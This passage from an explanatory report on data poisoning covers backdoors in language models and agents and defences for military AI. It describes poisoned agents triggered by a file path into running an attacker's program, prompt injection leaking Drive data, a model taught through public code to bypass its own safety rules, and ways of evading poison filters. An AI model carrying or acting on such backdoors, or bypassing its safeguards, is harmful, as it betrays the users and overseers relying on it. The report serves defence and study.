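Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied two of these gaps, the more harmful behaviour and the later training, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents, which carry out commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

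The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker would not have to plant anything. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest agent issued the hostile command on 92.7% of test prompts, the medium-sized one on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker had to place in the agent's input, the largest agent issued the command on only 10.5% of prompts. A military equivalent of the file path might be a directory name that exists only on one headquarters' network, although the download would fail on a network without internet access.

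These rates count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. An agent that issued it in 8% of attempts on every prompt would also score about 93%, so that score does not mean that 93% of individual attempts go wrong. Even an 8% rate may be enough for an attacker whose target uses the agent all day.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. In versions of the test tasks without the trigger, at most 0.06% of the agents' outputs contained the hostile command.

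The main experiment used a poison share of 0.1%, or about 100 million tokens, some 240 times as much as the 250 documents in Souly's gibberish study. Hu and colleagues still recorded some successes with the largest agent at a share of 0.0005%, about 500,000 tokens. A more useful backdoor is thus possible with little poison, but at a much lower success rate.

Further training on clean data can deactivate a backdoor, but does not always do so. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on a set with 4,500 examples of refusals. Poisoning 2% of these, or 90 examples, produced an attack success rate above 90%. In runs with 0.5% poison, however, further training on clean examples of preferred answers deactivated the backdoor. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of further training, but the attack success rate for their largest agent fell only from 92.0%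 to 91.3%. The two experiments differ in when the poison entered, how much there was and what it taught the model, so it is unclear why one backdoor survived. Model owners therefore cannot assume that fine-tuning on clean data has removed a backdoor.

In other cases 250 examples are too few. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports attempts to pass on misalignment, a broad tendency to give harmful answers, from one model to another through fine-tuning sets of about 30,000 examples. The tendency did not carry over when 250 of the examples were poisoned, and it carried over only weakly, and not in every run, when 750 to 3,000 were. Changing a model's general behaviour may be harder than teaching it one response to one trigger.

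The theory is also unsettled. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) contrasts the near-constant number with other recent work that relates a model's performance to the poisoned fraction of its data. Judging by the simple detector, both could be right about different attacks. How far ten false readings shift an average depends on the fraction of the data they make up, while the number may matter more for a mark that appears nowhere in the clean data.

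All these experiments used text, so the number 250 should not be applied to a drone's vehicle detector. A detector is usually much smaller than these models and trains on the same pictures many times. For the attack to work, it must also recognise the trigger at different sizes and angles, as with the printed patterns used for evasion. Some of these differences help the attacker and others help the defender. A red team could measure how many marked images an attack needs by adding increasing numbers of them to copies of the training set, retraining the detector each time, and reporting both clean accuracy and the attack success rate.

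### Routes into a military model

An army may hire a contractor to label its training data, which gives an outsider direct access to the answers *y*. Souly and colleagues note that developers of language models often collect fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though researchers have studied the practicality of this attack less than that of poisoning the public web.

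A few false labels would be hard to find in a large archive. Suppose, for illustration, that 250 of the 5 million frames on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform had false labels. An inspector who checked 1,000 frames at random would have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one of them. If the error was plausible, such as a tank marked as a truck, the inspector would probably assume a tired worker had made a mistake.

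An attacker can poison public sources without infiltrating the developer's systems. A developer who needs pictures of a rare vehicle may collect them from the web, where an opponent can publish altered pictures or give genuine ones the wrong captions. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, systems that help commanders make decisions generally work better with more data, which encourages armed forces to mix their own data with commercial and open-source material. For text, Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, equal to about 0.27% of a widely used training set. That share is well over a thousand times larger than the share of their largest model's training data made up by 250 poisoned documents.

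An opponent would need to break into a provider's archive to change the pixels in satellite images, but it can choose what appears in images of its own territory. It could build unusual structures or park vehicles in misleading places, and hope that analysts label the scene as it intends. The attack would be slow, and the opponent would rarely learn whether a particular image had reached a training set.

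A downloaded model may already contain a backdoor. For image models, the download is often a pretrained vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into a list of numbers. The developer then fine-tunes the encoder. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes an attack on such encoders in which fine-tuning activates the backdoor. Testing the encoder only when it arrives could therefore miss the backdoor, so the owner would also have to test the fine-tuned model.

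Mission data is the easiest for an opponent to reach but gives them the least control. They can put marked tractors in the example drone's view without breaking in, which they would have to do to change the stored data. However, the people who select and label the footage may still reject it. SABER's tests of poisoned data pipelines could show how much planted material gets through.

Commercial language models extend the problem to text that the armed forces did not collect. The Pentagon gives its staff access to such models through the GenAI.mil platform, which more than 1.3 million people had used within five months, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. Developers train these models partly on public web pages, so an attacker could try to reach military users by planting text on those pages, without accessing a military network.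 This possibility is not evidence that any model on the platform contains a backdoor.

Text on the web may change before a model trains on it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) shows that a comment posted on a website can end up in the text that data collectors extract. The researchers also tested what happens if a developer rephrases the text paragraph by paragraph before training. False claims in fluent prose survived in 65.3% of documents, compared with 1.2% for random characters. Among documents meant to make a model drop its safeguards, 70.0% kept the harmful content but only 6.7% kept the trigger.

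Rephrasing would therefore probably destroy most gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues used. It is much less effective against propaganda, because the attacker only needs the claim to survive, whatever the wording.

### Deception, retrieval, injection and error

A model can give a wrong or hostile answer without any poisoning. Its owner has to know the cause to find the right remedy.

| Cause | What has changed | What ends the effect |
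|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The weights, through the training data | Replacing the model |
| Battlefield deception | The scene in front of the sensor | Recognising the decoy or disguise |
| Contaminated retrieval | The documents a model looks up to answer a question | Removing or blocking the documents |
| Prompt injection | The instructions a model receives, through text hidden in a document or web page | Removing that text from the input |
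| Honest error | Nothing, since nobody has interfered | Correcting the answer, although the model may repeat it |

Prompt injection and backdoors both let an attacker use a piece of text to control what a model does, but prompt injection can work on a model whose weights have not been compromised. ExecutiveGov mentions an experiment in which malicious instructions in outside material led ChatGPT to leak personal data from a Google Drive account.

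The Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts, could be both poisoning training data and contaminating what models retrieve. According to ExecutiveGov, a study from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described the network's coordinated attempt to make AI models reproduce Russian disinformation. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network.

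These citations are better evidence of contaminated retrieval than of poisoning, because a chatbot that links to a page has usually looked it up. A tester could ask the same questions with web search switched off. If the chatbot still repeated a claim found only on the network's sites, the text had probably entered its training data. The false claim would do the same harm to an analyst on GenAI.mil either way, but the fixes differ. The developer could block the sites from search within a day, but would have to retrain the model or use some other method to change what it had learned.

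The near-boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026 looks like an honest error. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the incident. An intelligence report that circulated in the spring, during the war with Iran, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship but called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

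According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which also relays CNN's reporting, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Officials examined the underlying information only shortly before the planned boarding, when military aircraft were already in the air. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it is unclear whether the chatbot was the one on GenAI.mil.

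Homeland Security News Wire uses the incident as an example of the risks of combining different sources of data. Combining sources may have contributed to the error, but CNN's sources said only that the chatbot got the cargo wrong and didn't describe an intruder corrupting its data. An opponent could try to cause such an error by publishing false shipping records for a chatbot to find. The best protection against this kind of contaminated retrieval would be an analyst who reads the original manifest.

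Neither the Pravda network nor the ship is a confirmed case of poisoning in a military system. Bastian wrote when he announced SABER in March 2025 that researchers had demonstrated data poisoning and other attacks on AI mainly in controlled settings. A lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that no attack has taken place. A backdoor can leave a model's accuracy on clean inputs intact, so the owner may not know about it, and an armed force that found one would have good reason to keep it secret.

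### Poisoning as a weapon

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposes that the United States secretly poison the training data of opponents such as China and Russia. His legal basis is Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action, or operations abroad in which the government hides its role. The president must approve such operations in a formal finding, and Congress must be told. Conti argues that this would allow poisoning even in peacetime, led by an intelligence agency with Pentagon support. He suggests that an agent inside a laboratory or contractor might be the most effective way to deliver it. He accepts that the law of armed conflict does not bind such operations outside a war, but would apply its principles as policy. The United States would then poison only military models,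 expect a concrete military advantage and avoid excessive harm to civilians, for instance by choosing triggers that occur only in clearly defined military situations. He acknowledges that an opponent might retaliate, keep using a damaged system or blame the United States when that system killed civilians, and that American reliance on open-source, commercial and foreign data makes retaliation easier. The limit on civilian harm is the weakest part of his argument. The attacker does not control how the owner later retrains the model or where it is deployed, and experiments disagree on whether a backdoor survives further training, so a planner would have little basis for estimating how many civilians a poisoned targeting model might endanger.

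## Keeping poisoned data out and limiting its effect

A model's owner can try to keep poisoned data out of the archive, search the archive for it before training, or train in a way that limits the harm from any that remains. Each method works against attacks that the others miss, but all three fail against an opponent who supplies poisoned pictures that look legitimate.

### What a signature proves

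The first controls applied to new data concern its provenance, the verifiable record of where the data came from and who has changed it. *AI Data Security* (2025) describes such controls. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is not mandatory, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages defence companies and owners of national security systems to review it.

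Much of the advice depends on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one pixel of a photograph changes the number completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number. To sign a photograph, its owner computes the hash and combines it with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

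Suppose the example drone's camera signs every frame. If the signature still matches when training starts, nobody has changed the frame since it was signed, so checking signatures detects tampering with stored images. But a valid signature does not show that the scene was genuine or that the label is correct. The camera also signs images of decoy tanks, and a hostile labeller can sign false labels. An opponent who recovers a crashed drone may also recover its signing key, so the unit has to stop trusting the key of every drone it loses.

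Hashes also protect against some, but not all, attacks on public data. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses, not the pictures themselves. When the owner of an address lets it expire, an attacker can buy it and replace the picture. NSA and its partners estimate that about $1,000 often buys enough control for an effective attack, and in some cases $60 does. If the compiler of the list published a hash of each picture, a developer can detect and discard the replacements. A hash does not help if someone edits Wikipedia just before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, because the snapshot already contains the false text when its publisher computes the hash. The agencies recommend countering this by taking snapshots in random order, or by freezing edits until reviewers have checked them.

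### Records that make repair possible

The agencies also recommend a ledger that lets people add entries but not remove them. Whoever changes an item signs the change, and a cropped or resized picture becomes a new entry. Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the owner stops the run and audits the whole database.

Banerjee and Aarne would also use storage that physically allows each item to be written only once, require several people to approve any change to a dataset, and regularly recompute the hashes. They acknowledge that many such measures slow developers down, which is one reason companies have not adopted them.

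Labels also need records, including who drew each box and when. If a contractor's employee turns out to work for an opponent, the unit can find all that person's labels and have someone else redo them. With an inventory that links each model to the batches it trained on, the unit can identify which drones carry an affected model. Without it, the unit would have to ground all of them or guess.

These records let the owner work out what happened and undo it, provided someone eventually notices the poisoning. They do not stop an authorised person from adding poisoned data.

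### Filtering by outliers

An outlier filter looks for training items that differ from the rest. For pictures, software usually compares features, the numbers a model computes in its second-to-last layer, because pictures of similar objects have similar features. A simple filter removes pictures whose features lie furthest from the average of their class. In the earlier example of a detector with one sensor reading, such a filter would find all ten false decoys with a reading of 20.

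Clean-label poison is harder to find because its labels are correct. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who wants a model to classify one particular picture of an aeroplane as a frog. The attacker slightly alters pictures of frogs until their features resemble those of the aeroplane. The pictures still look like frogs to a person, so a labeller has no reason to object to the label "frog". As the model learns to place the altered frogs on the "frog" side of its decision boundary, the aeroplane ends up there too.

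Peri and colleagues developed a filter, Deep k-NN, that relies on these poisoned frog pictures having features similar to those of aeroplane pictures. For each picture, the filter finds the *k* pictures with the most similar features and removes the picture if its label is not the most common one among them. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 16 sets of 50 poisoned pictures.

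| Filter | Poisoned pictures removed | Clean pictures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% |
| Distance from the class average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% |
| Learned boundary around each class | 168 of 800 | 1.0% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% |

In a second test, the attacker did not know the model's weights, and the developer fine-tuned the model on only 500 pictures. Deep k-NN and the distance filter both removed nearly all the poison, but Deep k-NN also discarded 4.3% of the clean pictures, and the distance filter discarded 9.1%.

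Even a false-alarm rate of 0.6% causes problems in a large archive. If 250 of the 5 million frames on the Avengers Labs platform were poisoned and a filter found them all, it would also flag about 30,000 genuine frames. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged frames would be poisoned. Inspectors could not reliably identify those frames, because clean-label poison looks genuine. The ministry would have to discard all the flagged frames, including the 30,000 genuine ones, or risk keeping poisoned data.

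Rare vehicles would probably be the hardest to protect, because *k* has to be large enough for clean neighbours to outvote poisoned ones, and a rare class has few clean pictures. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports that the poison usually passed Deep k-NN when it outnumbered the pictures in the target's class. In one case, stopping the attack completely meant discarding more than 70 pictures, 45 of them clean. If a unit has 40 pictures of an air-defence vehicle, an opponent who wants to hide that vehicle might therefore need only slightly more than 40 poisoned pictures to get past the filter.

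### Attackers who plan for the filter

The high detection rates also depend on the attacker ignoring the filter. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) first tried existing attacks against five kinds of outlier filter, and none evaded them. They then designed attacks to evade the filters. With 3% poisoned data, a spam detector's error rose from 3% to 24% despite the filters.

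They placed poisoned items close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal to a filter that searches for isolated items. To get past filters that measure distance from an average, they searched for the most harmful items within the permitted distance. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) identifies the same weakness in common filters, which assume that poisoned data lies far from clean data.

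Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. They also attacked simple linear models, so the 24% does not apply to a vehicle detector. Their result still shows that a red team should test a filter with poisoned data designed to get past it, because a weak filter may look perfect against older attacks.

Knowing the attack in advance does not always help defenders detect poisoned data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a classifier trained to recognise four kinds of poisoned text, using 12,000 examples of each and 12,000 clean examples. On new examples, it picked the correct class out of five 40% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

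A filter also has to be extremely accurate if an attack depends more on the number of poisoned items than on their share of the training data. To get 250 documents past a filter that catches 99% of them, an attacker has to plant 25,000. Banerjee and Aarne put that at 29 million tokens, only 0.000029% of the training text they assume for a frontier model. They recommend keeping the filter's design secret and regularly planting known poisoned samples to check that nobody has disabled it. Catching these samples proves that the filter is running, but not that it would catch new kinds of poison.

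### A second labeller and a trusted test set

With duplicate labelling, two people label each frame independently and a third settles disagreements. Suppose 2 of a contractor's 100 labellers work for the opponent. If one randomly chosen person labels each frame, those two control 2% of the labels. If two people label each frame, both are hostile in only about one case in 5,000. This doubles the labelling cost, and in an archive of 5 million frames the two could still mislabel about 1,000 together. Duplicate labelling also does not stop clean-label poisoning, in which the opponent alters a picture of a tractor, for example, and both labellers correctly label it "tractor".

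Another check measures how new data affects the model. The owner keeps a trusted test set of pictures of known vehicles, taken by its own staff. It trains one model with a new batch and one without, then compares their errors on this set. In the single-reading detector, ten false decoys raised the share of missed vehicles from 0.13% to 1.5%. On a trusted set of 1,000 vehicles, that means about 15 misses instead of the expected one, which is hard to overlook. With only 100 vehicles, the owner would see one or two misses instead of none, which could be chance.

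The trusted set therefore needs many pictures of each type of vehicle that matters, but an army lacks that many pictures of rare vehicles. An opponent who knows which vehicles are in the set can target others, so the set's contents should stay secret. The check also misses backdoors, because none of the trusted pictures contains the trigger.

### Training that weakens poison

If poisoned data passes every filter, the owner can still reduce its effect through how they train the model. The NSA and its partners suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned data. This helps the single-reading detector but protects poorly against backdoors, as the experiments with 250 poisoned documents showed.

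*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists several other methods. Developers can blend training images with one another, which dilutes a trigger. They can fine-tune a copy of a suspect model on a small clean dataset and use it as a teacher for the original. Or they can use a training procedure meant to produce a clean model directly from poisoned data. These methods may work well against known attacks but are not guaranteed to work against new ones.

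Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, provide such a guarantee by splitting the data and letting many models vote. The method has three steps:

1. A hash function computes a number from each training item. The remainder after division by *k* decides which of *k* parts the item belongs to. Because the number depends only on the item itself, adding or removing other items never moves it.
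2. The developer trains a separate model on each part. Fixed random numbers and a fixed order of items ensure that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Each model votes on a new picture, and the class with the most votes wins. A fixed rule decides ties.

Suppose 100 models classify a picture, and 71 vote for "truck", 21 for "tank" and 8 for other types. An opponent who wants "tank" to win inserts or deletes items in the training data. Each insertion or deletion changes one part of the data and so affects at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches from "truck" to "tank", which cuts the lead by two. After 24 such switches, "truck" still leads by 47 to 45. A 25th would tie the vote at 46 each, and the tie-breaking rule would decide the result. The opponent therefore cannot change the result with 24 insertions or deletions, whatever the items contain.

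In general, the number of changes that a result is certain to withstand is

*ρ* = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

Here *n*₁ is the number of votes for the winner and *n*₂ the number for the runner-up. *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. For 71 and 21 votes, *ρ* is 24 or 25, depending on *t*. Levine and Feizi count an altered picture as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different part. A guarantee against 24 changes therefore covers 12 altered pictures.

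The owner does not need clean data to calculate *ρ*. If the archive already contains up to 24 inserted items, the models would have given the same answer without them. The certificate guarantees only that these items did not change the answer, which may still be wrong because the models are poor or the truck has netting over it.

### Why 250 items are too many for 100 models

If an opponent inserts 250 items, the hash function scatters them over the 100 parts. Each part has a 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance of receiving none of them, so around 92 models train on at least one poisoned item. The certificate assumes that a single poisoned item can change a model's vote, and 25 or 26 changed votes are enough to change the result, so it guarantees nothing in this case. Even a unanimous vote of *k* models can withstand at most *k*/2 changed votes, so a guarantee against 250 insertions would require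 at least 500 models, all in agreement.

An attack can still fail when the guarantee no longer holds, because one poisoned picture rarely changes a real model's answer. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured what happens beyond the guaranteed range. They put a black square on some of 1.28 million training pictures, labelled those pictures falsely, and counted how often the same square misled the trained models.

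| Trigger | Poisoned pictures | Success against one model | Success against a vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large square | 32 | 70% | 23% |
| Large square | 128 | 95% | 84% |
| Large square | 384 | 98% | 97% |
| Single pixel | 1,281 | 67% | 0.35% |
| Single pixel | 3,843 | 81% | 2% |

Voting greatly weakened the faint trigger, because a model needs many examples to learn it and each of the 16 models was trained on only about 80 of the 1,281 poisoned pictures. The large square was so easy to learn that voting helped only when there were few poisoned pictures. A mark that a drone must recognise from the air is probably closer to the large square, since it has to be conspicuous to show up.

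### The cost in accuracy and computing

Every model in the vote learns from only a fraction of the data, so a larger *k* usually means lower accuracy. Levine and Feizi tested this on three collections:

| Task | Models | Accuracy without attack | Changes that half the test pictures withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89% | 20 |
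| Traffic signs | 100 | 56% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 45% | No guarantee for half the pictures |

When 3,000 models each learned the digits from only 20 examples, each was right about half the time, but their vote was right 93% of the time. For photographs and traffic signs, splitting the data among more models lowered accuracy and weakened the guarantee, because poor models disagree and leave the winning answer with a small lead. Wang and Feizi found that accuracy fell more steeply on a task with 1,000 classes, from 53% for a single model to 36% for a vote of three and 18% for a vote of 16. Telling similar military vehicles apart also requires fine distinctions, and armies have few pictures of some types.

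Training does not have to take longer. Wang and Feizi made each of the 16 models smaller, and total training time fell from 5.3 to 2.9 hours. However, classifying 50,000 pictures took 119 seconds instead of 15, because every model had to classify every picture. That would probably be too slow for a drone that processes live video on a small computer. The unit could instead run the vote at its base to check the onboard model's answers on recorded footage, but the guarantee would not cover the onboard model.

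One improved version of the method, described in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), uses each item in more than one model, in a pattern that strengthens the guarantee. Better voting schemes may add little more. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), an unproven conjecture implies that voting already comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model learns from as few examples as possible. If the conjecture holds, further progress would have to come from models that need less data.

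Much less accuracy is lost if the owner trusts the pictures and is worried only about false labels. All the models can then share features learned from the whole archive, and only the labels are split among them. Levine and Feizi reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way with 1,000 models, and the predictions for half the test pictures withstood 392 changed labels.

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels an attacker must change to alter the prediction of each model in an ensemble. The standard certificate assumes that one is enough. In their best case on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 10 models was certified to withstand 26.5% more changed labels, at the median, than 1,000 models under the standard certificate. The exact calculation applies to infinitely wide networks,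 which are a mathematical idealisation, so an owner could not apply it directly to a drone's detector.

Most of this research concerns classifiers that give a whole picture one label. Before counting votes from detectors, the owner would also have to decide which boxes from different models refer to the same vehicle.

### When the enemy helps to compose the data

The most difficult case for the example drone is an opponent who paints the same mark on tractors near the front. The frames carry valid signatures, two honest labellers write "tractor", and the trusted test set does not contain the mark. An outlier filter might flag the mark, but it would also flag every new kind of mud or netting. Sharing features across all the pictures is unsafe in this case because the pictures themselves are poisoned.

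The unit can still quarantine new footage by keeping it in a separate store that the training program cannot read until the checks are complete. The NSA and its partners call for verification each time new data enters a model, and advise owners not to store suspicious data at all. Discarding suspicious data suits web pictures better than battlefield footage, which is hard to replace and can reveal what the opponent is trying. During quarantine, analysts could look for marks that are common on one type of vehicle in the new footage but absent from older footage. They could also send another drone to see whether a suspicious vehicle ever moves.

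If the unit quarantines footage for two months, its drones will fly during that time with models that have not been trained on new enemy netting. The unit could shorten the quarantine for pictures the enemy did not influence, such as photographs of its own vehicles under captured nets.

Abrupt changes in the data are not a reliable guide to what should be held back. NSA and its partners advise that slow changes in a model's performance more likely come from natural drift and abrupt ones from an attack. But an army may issue new camouflage to every unit within a week, which causes an abrupt change without any attack on the model. A patient opponent can also poison the data gradually, adding a few marked tractors a month, and a backdoor need not change measured performance at all.

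The unit should also count poisoned data by source rather than by frame. A drone that circles one marked tractor may record 250 frames of it. If the voting method assigns each frame to a part of the training data separately, about 92 of 100 models will train on that tractor. If the unit assigns all frames from one place to the same part, the tractor can change only one model's vote. The guarantee then applies to the number of poisoned places, and the opponent would have to stage scenes in about 25 of them to overturn a vote of 71 to 21. This works only if the opponent cannot falsify the location records. Each model would also train on less varied terrain, which could make it less accurate.

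For web data, the agencies similarly suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. In both cases, the opponent has to control many sources at once.

The unit could also split the data by time. Wang and Feizi mention a variant, Temporal Aggregation, that trains models on data from different periods and can guarantee results against poisoning that starts too late or is too brief. Suppose the unit trained 12 models, each on a different month, and they voted 10 to 2 for "truck". Poisoning any three months of data could not change the result. But models trained on last summer's data may be of little use in snow, and the guarantee no longer holds if the opponent has been placing marked tractors all year.

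Every version of voting also assumes that the models share nothing else. If they all start from the same downloaded vision encoder with a backdoor in it, they may all fail at once. To avoid this, the unit would have to train from scratch, which takes more data than it probably has, or find a supplier it trusts.

### When the buyer cannot see the data

An armed force that buys a commercial language model usually has neither the training data nor the right to inspect it. It can sign and hash the weights it receives to check that nobody has replaced them since delivery. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer controls even this check.

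The main remaining safeguard is assurance from the developer. NSA and its partners recommend that buyers consider requiring formal certification that a model's training data contained no *known* compromised data. A developer could honestly certify this even if the data contained undiscovered poison. The agencies concede that filtering at the scale of the web is "a best-effort endeavor", so they would like developers to describe their filters and supply test results. These results are more useful than a certificate if the tests included poison designed to pass the filter.

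Developers' filters have reportedly failed at least once. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it how to bypass its own safety rules. They rely on an account that the researcher co-wrote. If that account is accurate, one person without inside access was able to poison the model.

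Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers and having them check each other's work. This is the voting idea with very few models. It helps most against an insider at one company and less against poison on public web pages, because several developers may have collected the same pages.

The buyer has more control if it fine-tunes the model on its own documents. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to text, which a model produces one token at a time. A change to an early token affects everything after it, so separate guarantees for each token would not hold for a whole sentence. The paper therefore distinguishes between stability, where poison cannot change any token, and validity, where it cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often the more useful property, because poison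 that changes the first word of a report from "The" to "A" does little harm compared with poison that changes the coordinates a model passes to another program.

In their tests, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee that such calls to other programs were valid when an attacker changed up to 0.5% of the training set. Voting reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. It also slows down the answers, because each one requires output from many models. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes the answers faster but weakens the guarantee.

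These guarantees cover only the data that the buyer splits among the models. Every voting model starts from the same commercial weights, so the guarantees don't extend to what the commercial model learned before the buyer received it. For that earlier training, the buyer has to trust the developer or search the finished model for signs of a backdoor.

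## Finding a backdoor in a trained model

Suppose an army buys a trained vehicle detector from a contractor and receives the weights but not the training data. It cannot filter the data or train an ensemble on it. Its engineers can run the model on any picture and read every weight, and from this they must work out whether some mark, known only to an attacker, would make the model ignore a tank.

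IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to study this problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors or public repositories and cannot see how the supplier trained them.

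### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one input in a million. The probability that *n* random tests include it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is one millionth. For 10,000 tests, this is about 1%. The engineers would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

Testers might not notice a backdoor even if one of their test pictures contains the trigger. A detector that gets 5% of ordinary pictures wrong makes about 500 mistakes in 10,000 tests, and a failure caused by the trigger would look like any other mistake.

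One in a million is also a generous assumption, because an attacker will prefer a mark that never occurs naturally. A square of 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. The attacker knows the pattern and decides when to show it, so they do not depend on chance. The engineers therefore need a method that searches for the trigger or for traces it left in the model.

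### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion starts from a wrong answer and works back to an input that would cause it. For the vehicle detector, the engineers could proceed as follows:

1. They choose a pair of classes, such as "tank" and "tractor", and collect some clean pictures of tanks.
2. They lay a random patch over each picture and calculate how the model's output responds to each pixel of the patch.
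3. They adjust the patch to make "tractor" more likely and repeat this many times, while penalising large patches.
4. They do the same for other pairs of classes and compare the patches.

In symbols, they look for a pattern *δ* and a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

minimise over *m* and *δ* the sum over the pictures of *L*(*f*((1 − *m*)*x* + *mδ*), "tractor") + *λ*‖*m*‖

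The number *λ* sets the penalty for a large patch. It usually takes a large patch to make a clean model classify most tanks as tractors. In a model with a backdoor, one pair of classes may stand out because a very small patch is enough to change the classification. The engineers can then print that patch and test it.

With 15 types of vehicle there are 210 such pairs, and each needs its own search. The method also assumes that the trigger is small and always looks much the same. TrojAI's testers challenged this assumption with triggers that tinted the whole picture, like a photo filter, so there was no small patch to find.

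Clean models can trigger false alarms, because small calculated patches can fool them too. Some also learn misleading shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". The TrojAI testers trained their models to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, so that planted backdoors would stand out. A buyer's model may not have been trained this way, so a detector could raise more false alarms on it than it did in TrojAI. These alarms may still be useful, since an opponent could also exploit a natural weakness.

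### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis does not require running the model at all. One method, from a team at the University of California, San Diego, examines only the last layer of a classifier. This layer computes a score for each class *c*:

*s*<sub>*c*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *W*<sub>*cj*</sub>*h*<sub>*j*</sub>

The *h*<sub>*j*</sub> are features from the previous layer, and in most common designs they are never negative. For a trigger to make the model classify every kind of vehicle as a "tractor", the tractor score must be the highest for a much wider range of features than the other scores are. Training therefore tends to give "tractor" unusually many positive weights.

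The engineers add up the weights for each class and look for an outlier. Suppose nine classes have sums between 1.8 and 2.3, and "tractor" has 4.0. The gap between "tractor" and the next-highest class is 1.7, which is 77% of the whole range of 2.2. Such a large gap would seldom arise by chance with ten classes. However, this method looks for triggers that work on every class, so it may miss a trigger that affects only tanks.

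Other teams trained a second program to recognise poisoned models. They collected many models known to be clean or poisoned, computed statistics such as the mean and spread of the weights in each layer, and let the program learn which statistics differed between the two groups. One team first subtracted the weights of a clean reference model, leaving mainly the later changes. The subtraction works well when the supplier has fine-tuned a known public model, so an army has a reason to ask its contractor which model the contractor started from.

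Two models can behave identically with their internal units in a different order, which makes individual weights hard to compare. Sorting the weights by size first helps. For one set of traffic-sign recognition models, sorting raised a detector's score from 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.90 out of 1. Large models remain difficult to check because many small changes spread across the model can add up to a strong backdoor.

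### Examining internal activations

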